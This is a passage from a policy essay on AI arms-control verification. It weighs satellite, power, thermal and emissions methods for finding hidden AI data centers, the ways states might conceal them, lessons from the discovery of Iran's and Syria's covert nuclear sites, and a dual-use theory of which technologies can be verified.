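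By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had located an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media. Its survey covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI compares this with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

This is impressive work for a small group without secret sources, but 46 percent is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site. Most of the data centers belong to American companies that weren't trying very hard to hide them, and a covert project wouldn't issue a press release for searchers to start from. The other 54 percent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that sites below 100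 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

The Federation of American Scientists judges ordinary satellite photographs to be good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. One reason is that commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters. A 2,000 square meter building would fill 20 pixels, enough to show that something is there but not to show any cooling fans. Governments with their own satellites can search far more land in detail, but their analysts still have to decide which of many industrial buildings deserve a closer look.

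Construction gives observers more time and more to see. At Omaha, Google began clearing land in November 2021, and the first building was running in April 2024. In between, satellites could record the foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling equipment. Images of the foundations may even show where the rows of computers will go, before a roof hides the layout. At Ajman, Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Observers caught this exaggeration easily because they already knew the site's location.

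### Clymer's satellite classifier

Clymer tested a more systematic method in 2025. He built a classifier to decide whether a satellite image shows a data center and tried it on facilities of known power capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

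The result fits the physical explanation, since data centers below about the same size use more ordinary equipment instead of cooling towers. But four misses are very little evidence about small sites. If the program could recognize half of them, it would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e limit rests on this one analysis. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those publicly known.

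A search of a whole country would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If it checked 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate. Clymer's result is good evidence that an undisguised 10 MW data center looks different from other buildings, but much weaker evidence that a search would find one designed to look like something else.

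### Where each method stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten assess the main detection methods for sites of different sizes, starting with sites that nobody has tried to hide. For these, satellites work well at 10,000 H100 equivalents and above. They become unreliable at 1,000, where the chillers look like those on a hotel, and at 100 nothing visible from outside identifies the site. Because satellites can observe a site without the host country's permission, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using them first to screen for large sites, then confirming the findings with other methods.

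Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and pick out details a few centimeters across. These images help with doubtful cases but show only the exterior, so the method fails at about the same sizes. A state can also close its airspace, and one with a large hidden project would have good reason to.

Electricity records help distinguish a data center, whose load is high and nearly flat, from most commercial buildings, which use much less power at night. At 10,000 H100e, a steady 10 MW load is obvious to the utility, but it doesn't identify the customer as an AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, as do 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. At 1 MW, similar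 customers also include large hospitals and cold stores. At 0.1 MW, there are millions in the United States alone.

Electricity records help only if the utility shares them, and in a covert state project the utility would probably answer to the government that was hiding the site. The records are most useful when combined with overhead images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose.

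Deliberate hiding weakens all three methods. A state can disguise a building from satellites and aircraft, and it can stay out of electricity records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say the effects of active concealment are very uncertain, and they don't estimate the chance that a determined state would get caught. Their conclusion seems right, but a treaty negotiator most needs to know that chance.

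Heat-sensing satellites might narrow the gap. As Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. It shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were idle, which an ordinary photograph can't. That information would help an analyst judge whether a supposed warehouse was full of running machines. SatVu launched a replacement satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. But the image probably shows a Rockdale mine that uses about 700 MW, some 70 times the power of a 10,000 H100e site. The sensor works on a huge, well-known facility, but the image doesn't establish that it could find a small one among thousands of warm industrial roofs.

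Other sensors have similar limits. Most of the traffic in a training run stays on the internal network, where outsiders can't intercept it without breaking in. Vibration from pumps and fans can reveal underground machinery, but only to instruments close to the site, so an agency would use them to confirm an existing suspicion.

### What it would cost to blend in

Underground and underwater sites are probably not the best places to hide a data center, though they are the most obvious. A mine or tunnel hides the computers, but the builders have to remove rock, bring in power and carry the heat out. Teague and colleagues find that cool seawater solves the heat problem and that satellites would be unlikely to notice a warm patch above machines 35 meters down. Building and repairing an underwater site would be harder to hide than its heat, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables,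 and fewer can lay the power cables it would need. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run about once every three hours, and such failures would be very difficult to repair on the seabed.

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary-looking industrial building the easiest cover for an undeclared data center. Trucks can deliver the equipment in normal shipments, and workers can come and go without raising suspicion. A large cooling plant beside a small building would also stand out less among factories that already have heavy power lines and cooling towers.

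The cost depends on how much industry the state gives up or builds to disguise the data center. Diverting 130 MW from a smelter reduces its metal output, while adding 130 MW requires new transformers and probably new generating capacity. Traffic could also expose the site, because a real factory takes in raw materials and ships out goods. A plant that used as much power as a smelter but sent out few trucks would look odd to anyone who compared its power use with its traffic. Thermal images might also show heat in the wrong part of the building. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that their suppliers' public statements and private records could help expose a hidden site. Teague and colleagues accept that a disguised building on land may be easier to detect once it is running than one on the seabed.

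Some large commercial data centers already operate without conspicuous cooling equipment. The standard Amazon Web Services data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. This is an exception to the idea that cooling equipment reveals any site above 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space, which would help observers. For now, negotiators can't assume that every large site looks like the ones in Clymer's test.

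Generating power on site removes the project from the utility's records, but it puts a power station next to the data center. A gas turbine turns perhaps 40 percent of its fuel energy into electricity. To supply 130 MW, it would burn fuel at a rate of 325 MW and give off 195 MW of waste heat, on top of the 130 MW from the computers. The turbines are also easy to see from the air. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs commissioned by campaigners in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had permits for 15.

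Satellites can also detect exhaust gas. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the newer and larger site. They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. A single image is too noisy to show a plume reliably, so they rotated two weeks of images to align the wind direction and averaged them. A plume appeared in December 2025. From March to mid-August 2026, the plant emitted an average of about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, roughly 19 times the rate implied by its permit for 41 turbines with pollution controls. The company was still relying on temporary turbines, and by late July only 14 of the 69 on site had the controls.

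Emissions at the permitted level, about 47 kilograms an hour, would have been too faint for the method to detect. A state could therefore remove this trace by installing standard pollution controls, which would cost money but raise no suspicion. A smaller plant might not need them. At 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate that Gauld and colleagues infer for uncontrolled turbines, a 130 MW plant would emit about 120 kilograms an hour. Their two-week estimates have a random error of more than 200 kilograms an hour, so the method would probably miss the plume. Gauld and colleagues also knew where the plant was and had images from before it opened. Exhaust gas is a strong clue at the scale of Colossus 2, which needs nearly 1 GW, but a weak one for a site with 100,000 H100s.

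A small nuclear reactor would avoid the exhaust. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so reactors of the right size already exist. But the state would then have to hide a reactor as well as a data center, and Syria failed to hide one at al-Kibar even after disguising the building around it.

Splitting the project among many smaller sites is the most serious challenge to physical detection. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be below the size that satellites can detect well. Google has already trained models across several data centers, and researchers have been reducing how much data distant sites need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state would accept a 30 percent higher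 cost for secrecy. That figure is illustrative, and nobody has shown publicly how much more it would cost to train a frontier model across 20 hidden sites.

Each added site also needs its own guards, technicians, power connection and cover story, as well as fast links to the others. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 97 percent chance of staying secret, the chance of all 20 staying secret would be only 54 percent (0.97 to the 20th power). In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one engineer who had worked at several sites could expose them together, and once analysts had identified one site, they would know what the others looked like.

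More efficient chips will make it easier to split a data center across smaller sites. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, 5,000 H100e would need only about 1 MW of IT power, no more than the equipment in a large supermarket or hotel uses. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should focus on tracking chips from the factory onward and treat the search for data centers as a second line of defense.

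## Hidden nuclear sites: Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar

Past searches for hidden nuclear sites are the closest record of how a search for a hidden AI data center might go. Natanz and Fordow in Iran and al-Kibar in Syria were all large construction projects that their governments hid from international inspectors. All three became known before they had produced any bomb material, though the reactor at al-Kibar was within weeks or months of starting up.

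A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas at high speed in thousands of tubes to raise that share to about 4 percent for power-station fuel or 90 percent for a weapon. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. Natanz and Fordow are centrifuge plants, while al-Kibar was a reactor.

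The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects the civilian programs of states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration.

### Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop

Iran was building two centrifuge plants near Natanz, a town in the center of the country, when the site became public in 2002. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) describes a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000.

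The exile group that exposed Natanz said Iran officially called it a project to stop the desert from spreading, and that a front company, Kala Electric, handled the work. The company, which the IAEA calls Kalaye Electric, had a workshop in Tehran that passed for a clock factory. Engineers there made centrifuge parts and, as Iran later admitted, tested centrifuges with uranium gas.

Iran's open nuclear program provided a different sort of cover. Iran declared a plant at Isfahan but misstated what it was for. In July 2000 it gave the IAEA the design of the plant, which would turn uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use, and said the gas would go abroad for enrichment. Inspectors visited regularly during construction. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran acknowledged only after declaring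 Natanz that it meant to enrich the gas at home.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly against the rules. Iran's arrangement with the IAEA required it to supply a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under such a rule, a state could build for years before it had to tell anyone. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at the pilot plant on June 25, 2003, so the deadline would have fallen in late December 2002. The breaches that the IAEA listed in June 2003 mainly concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting it, and the places where Iran stored and processed it. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version of the rule, which requires notice as soon as it decides to build.

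On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington. It described the site as a nuclear fuel production plant but did not say that it was for centrifuges. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial satellite images of the site and concluded that it was probably a centrifuge plant. The builders had not yet finished burying the two main halls. Analysts would have learned much less from later images, in which concrete and earth covered the roofs.

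Who found Natanz first is still in dispute. The exile group credits its own network inside Iran. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued in 2006 that American intelligence agencies already knew about the site and that the group had not discovered it. Others have suggested that Israeli intelligence passed the information to the group to make it public without exposing the source. The group's mistake about the site's purpose doesn't settle the matter, because it could have come from a partial leak or from a witness who had seen only the construction. At least one government probably knew about Natanz before the public did.

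In September 2002 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, about the press reports. Aghazadeh had just announced a plan for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades, which provided a civilian reason for a large fuel program. They agreed on a visit in October, but it did not take place until February 2003. Iran then showed ElBaradei both plants and said it had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings in the smaller one.

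Iran no longer denied having the plants, but it insisted that it had developed its centrifuges by simulation, without testing them on uranium. The IAEA doubted that Iran could have got so far that way and asked to see the Kalaye Electric workshop. Iran refused at first, then opened part of it in March and all of it in May. Iran did not let inspectors take samples until August, when they saw that it had considerably altered the building.

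Environmental sampling can detect uranium enrichment even after a site has been renovated. Enrichment leaves microscopic uranium particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with cloth or filter paper. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, then measures what share of the uranium is uranium-235. A share well above the natural 0.7 percent means somebody enriched it. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 American study, rates it highly likely that sampling at a suspect site would detect any significant undeclared enrichment.

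The samples from Kalaye Electric contained low-enriched and highly enriched particles that matched nothing Iran had declared. In March, inspectors had also noticed that a cylinder of uranium gas imported in 1991 was lighter than it should have been, and Iran had blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms. In October, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002.

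Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad, and by 2005 the IAEA had largely accepted this after comparing the particles with parts from Pakistan. But this explanation contradicted Iran's earlier claim that its enrichment program was home-grown. The samples showed that Iran had made false statements about testing and imports, although on their own they would have led inspectors to overestimate how far Iran had enriched uranium.

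Tips without samples were harder to judge. In 2003, published reports placed enrichment work at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran. Inspectors visited three locations there on October 5 and saw nothing they could link to enrichment.

By November 2003, Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges. In that time it had imported parts, trained engineers, tested machines and brought a pilot plant into operation. It had made only small amounts of enriched uranium, and it said its centrifuges had never enriched above 1.2 percent. That month it agreed to suspend enrichment, and the suspension lasted until 2006. Exposure had delayed the program, but Iran still had its engineers and plants.

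### Fordow

Fordow was smaller than Natanz and much better protected. Iran built it inside a mountain near the city of Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The site was on a Revolutionary Guard base, where guards and tunnels would not seem unusual. Webster's speculation about Beijing Military City involves the same kind of cover.

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its location at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had followed the site for several years, and that Iran had written the letter because it had learned that they knew about the plant. How the agencies found Fordow is still mostly secret, so the case is poor evidence for any particular method of detection.

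Fordow's size was evidence that it was meant for weapons. Iran had planned more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz to make fuel for power stations, and Fordow's 3,000 could not have supplied even one large reactor. They could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a backup in case somebody bombed Natanz, which was a reasonable fear but didn't explain why the backup had to be secret.

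Fordow also revived the argument about notice. Iran said it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007 and had not decided to build the plant until that year. The IAEA replied that Iran could not drop the stricter rule on its own, and pointed to satellite images of earlier construction at the mountain.

Fordow had not enriched any uranium when it was disclosed, but secrecy had let Iran nearly finish a plant that an enemy would struggle to destroy from the air. Iran opened the plant to inspectors and kept it, and by late 2022 was enriching uranium there to 60 percent. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025 with some of its largest conventional bombs.

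### What inspectors can see in Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Fordow and Natanz were part of a 12-day Israeli and American campaign. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). Another war began on February 28, 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

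The IAEA therefore cannot check what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent before the first attacks. Satellites can still photograph rubble, vehicles and tunnel entrances, but they cannot measure what is inside sealed cylinders underground.

Inspectors know even less about a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it one day before the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Despite Iran's declaration, inspectors know little more about the plant than they would if it were secret.

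Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran cites security concerns. Whatever Iran's real motives, a state that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its equipment is. MAIM's threat of sabotage would also make states less willing to accept the inspections that could show an attack was unnecessary.

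### Al-Kibar

Syria began building a reactor around 2001 in a canyon near the Euphrates, in its eastern desert. North Korea helped, and the design followed that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and carbon dioxide gas to carry away heat. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives the fullest official account of how the reactor was discovered.

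Syria relied more on making the building look unremarkable than on a cover story. After finishing the main hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a light roof to hide its outline, which was much like Yongbyon's. An earth mound blocked the view from the bottom of the canyon. The site had no cooling tower because pumps were to bring river water to an underground tank and a separate pipe was to return the hot water to the river.

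David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2008 that Syria had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the cooling, ventilation and power lines at al-Kibar, according to *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008). Their work explained why the building had no tall stack for venting gas like the one at Yongbyon, a question raised earlier in Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008).

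American officials also noted that no power lines left the building. Without them, the building was harder to recognize as a reactor. But once officials knew it was one, the missing lines were evidence that Syria had not built it to generate electricity.

Syria also left al-Kibar without visible defenses. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) describes a site with no obvious security and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, where animals wandered among the rubble. Missile batteries would have marked the building as important, but without them it was easy to bomb. At Fordow, the mountain gave Iran both secrecy and protection.

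Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), a magazine investigation that draws on Israeli authors and former Syrian officials, describes how Syria tried to keep its own people from revealing the project. The general in charge, Mohammed Suleiman, distrusted electronic communications, so he had motorcycle couriers carry paper plans in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director at a Syrian research center said that staff visited the site for specific tasks and learned nothing outside their own field.

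The first clue came in 2001, when American agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. They later traced these contacts back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large building that was already complete on the outside, but they couldn't tell what it was.

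The United States identified the building at al-Kibar as a reactor in the spring of 2007, after obtaining dozens of photographs taken inside and outside it at different stages of construction. Analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in satellite images. They traced one ventilation duct from a room inside to the window where it emerged, then found the same duct in a picture from above. The photographs also showed the top of the reactor, where the pattern of openings for fuel and control rods closely matched Yongbyon's.

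The officials would not say where the photographs came from. Ogle Earth (2008), a blog about satellite imagery, cites the Institute's finding that Israel gave the CIA the decisive evidence. Al Majalla repeats two accounts of how Israel got it. In the first, by the American scholar David Makovsky, Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 and copied files from his computer. In the second, they broke into a senior official's laptop at a London hotel in July. But the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service briefed the prime minister on March 8, so a July break-in would have come too late to be the original source. If Makovsky is right, Othman kept on his computer the secrets that Suleiman had used couriers to protect.

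American officials had high confidence that the building in Syria was a reactor, but at the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Korea was helping at the site itself. They believed the plutonium was for weapons because they could see no other use for it, but they had low confidence in that conclusion, since they had found neither a reprocessing plant nor any work on a bomb. When reporters asked where the fuel would have come from, the officials had nothing they could share.

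Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007. Syria blew up the remains on October 10, covered them with earth and put up a metal building on top. But removing the light outer walls exposed thick concrete structures whose layout matched the photographs. By then outside researchers were searching too. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified the building in a commercial image taken on August 10, before the strike. Unlike earlier searchers, they knew from news of the raid that there was something in eastern Syria to find.

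Syria denied the allegations, and President Bashar al-Assad called the building "a military site under construction", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Several experts, including ElBaradei, were skeptical of the early reports, according to the NTI profile of the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and took samples that contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Syria blamed the Israeli missiles for the uranium and refused further access. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the next month its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

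SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015), a paper on its website, disputed that conclusion because the pumping station had no visible reserve, so a power failure could have led to a meltdown. The objection was fair, but nobody had excavated the cooling system.

The evidence became much stronger after Assad fell in December 2024. In September 2025 Grossi reported that samples from one of three related sites contained processed uranium, some of it consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). A year later, inspectors who had excavated al-Kibar with the new government's help confirmed that the cooling system was consistent with a reactor. The IAEA also established that Syria had hidden a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*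 (2026). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports.

Syria nearly completed a working reactor in secret. Grossi said that only the fuel remained to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). If the photographs had arrived a few months later, Israel might have had to decide whether to bomb a running reactor and risk spreading radioactive material. The discovery of al-Kibar, though widely known, did not lead inspectors to the rest of the program. The fuel stayed out of their reach for another 19 years, until a new government chose to reveal it.

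### How a data center compares

A data center is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant because it uses much more electricity. The National Academies estimate that 10,000 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for about ten bombs a year, using some 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the same power would run 300 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 megawatts in roughly 2,000 square meters, or 5,000 watts per square meter, compared with 30 for the centrifuge hall. At the same power per centrifuge, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would have needed about 90 kilowatts.

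Reactors give off far more heat, and the National Academies concluded in 2005 that a state could hardly hide one that was producing plutonium, because infrared sensors on satellites would detect it. They were considering a 250 megawatt reactor, about ten times the size of Yongbyon's. Al-Kibar produced no heat because it never ran. A data center is also cold until its owner switches it on, so during construction observers have to rely on evidence from the building, the deliveries and the people.

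| | Centrifuge plant | Plutonium reactor | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or heat | 0.3 MW for 10,000 centrifuges | About 25 MW of heat at Yongbyon's size | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100e |
| Physical traces | Particles of enriched uranium | Uranium particles, and radioactive by-products once it runs | None that are specific to AI |
| Recognizable interior | Rows of linked centrifuges | Fuel channels and a thick concrete vessel | Racks of servers, whatever the workload |
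| Special supplies | Uranium gas and centrifuge parts | Uranium fuel and pure graphite | AI chips and their memory |

AI inspectors would have nothing like the samples from Kalaye Electric. A training run leaves no physical residue, and a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. The hardware traces that Unemployment Labs found in published weights are the closest equivalent so far.

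Accounting carries over better to AI. The 1.9 kilograms of missing gas in Iran and the 50,000 processors that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites are the same kind of clue. Both could have had an innocent explanation, but samples helped disprove Iran's. To disprove such an explanation, an AI inspector would need to find the chips or have reliable records or a witness.

Photographs would also prove less about a hidden AI project than they did about al-Kibar. Those pictures were decisive because almost nothing except a reactor has such a pattern of fuel and control-rod channels. A photograph of server racks in a supposed warehouse would expose an undeclared data center but would not show what the computers were running. Size is a weaker clue too, because the same cluster of AI chips can suit either a commercial service or a covert project, whereas Fordow was too small for its civilian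 explanation.

The discovery of al-Kibar is probably the most useful precedent. Investigators noticed suspicious contacts, then learned which region was involved, found the building and identified its purpose. Satellites were essential in the middle of this process but did not start or finish it. The suppliers and specialists in a covert AI project might also attract attention through their contacts, but many would have ordinary commercial reasons to meet, unlike North Korean reactor engineers in Syria.

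In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously hopeful about what the nuclear record implies for AI. The older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. There has been no known major failure under the strongest version of the system, in which Additional Protocols give inspectors wider access. Baker argues that checking AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system that they can expand later.

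That is a reasonable hope for known data centers. The record gives less reason for confidence about hidden ones, partly because it would not include undiscovered failures. Iran also stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2006, three years before it disclosed Fordow. The protocol's wider inspection rights were useful only while Iran chose to honor them.

Late discovery would also be more harmful in AI. American agencies took about four years to go from suspecting nuclear cooperation in Syria to identifying the reactor, and Israel still had time to destroy it before it ran. An AI data center may take two or three years to build, but the training run in the opening example would take only 90 days. Bombing al-Kibar deprived Syria of its means of making plutonium. If a state had already copied its trained model to another site, bombing the data center would destroy the chips but leave the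 state with the model.

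## Hiding the purpose of AI work rather than its existence

After inspectors saw Natanz in 2003, Iran stopped denying that the plant existed and argued about what it was for. A state with a frontier AI project could acknowledge the facility from the start and hide only its purpose. Large data centers full of AI chips are now ordinary commercial property, so the project could run inside one without a secret building.

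A company that sells a chatbot and a state that wants a weapon or superintelligence both begin by training a large general model on text and code. This takes the same chips, buildings, cooling and engineering skills, and much of the same software. The differences come late, in the data developers add near the end of training and in what they ask the finished model to do. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker break in.

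Using an openly owned site also avoids most of the clues that expose an undeclared one. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Google's Omaha site at 199,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026. The 10,000 H100s in the opening example would be about 5 percent of that capacity. The project would not require smuggled chips or new cooling towers, and the site's electricity bill would hardly change. No evidence suggests that Google has done this, but a rival could not rule it out from satellite images.

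### A theory of dual-use technology

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are developed differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no cargo ship needs, but a fermenter has no outward sign of its purpose.

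Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is higher when the technology has more uses and when each additional use costs less. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, while motor vehicles have many.

Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look, and integration determines how much else they would learn. An inspector at a nuclear power station finds out little about the host country's tanks and aircraft. An inspector at a drone factory might discover weaknesses in other military drones, or trade secrets about power systems. The theory therefore makes a prediction for each combination:

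| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for arms control. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" where inspections would reveal too much. Example: cyber weapons |

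A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect them, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

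A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the Mir space station, officially a civilian project, would give the Soviet military cover for research on antisubmarine and antisatellite warfare. The Soviets had similar fears about the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on antisatellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

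Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. They graded 23 cases as strongly supporting it, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That is a good record, though they already knew the outcomes when they did the grading. Only five cases are in the dead zone, and their summary lists no attempt at an agreement for one of those, motor vehicles.

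### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. The chips and buildings look alike whatever their purpose, and civilian and military models share most of their development. They also suggest, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AI could cut the time needed to convert a civilian system to military use from months to hours. An extra copy of a model costs almost nothing, so AI spreads easily into new uses.

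Military AI is easiest to recognize when it is deployed, because armed forces often run sensitive software on isolated networks. Vaynman and Volpe propose that states make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI by giving it its own hardware or safety protocols. But a company can train a model in a commercial data center and then copy it to an isolated network. The network would show that a military was using AI, but the training would still look commercial.

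Some writers see no usable line between military and civilian AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. It contrasts AI with uranium, whose enrichment inspectors can measure. NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, considers it a category error to count and cap AI like weapons, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories and talent. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, a bystander cannot see AI in use, whereas past treaties relied on visible tests, quantities or use.

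Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to tell apart, which is true from outside, where an enrichment plant looks the same whatever its purpose. The uranium comparison also holds, because inspectors inside can take samples, as they did at Kalaye Electric.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction for AI is an extrapolation, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies in the test. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and their 2025 chapter describes AI as this kind of enabling technology.

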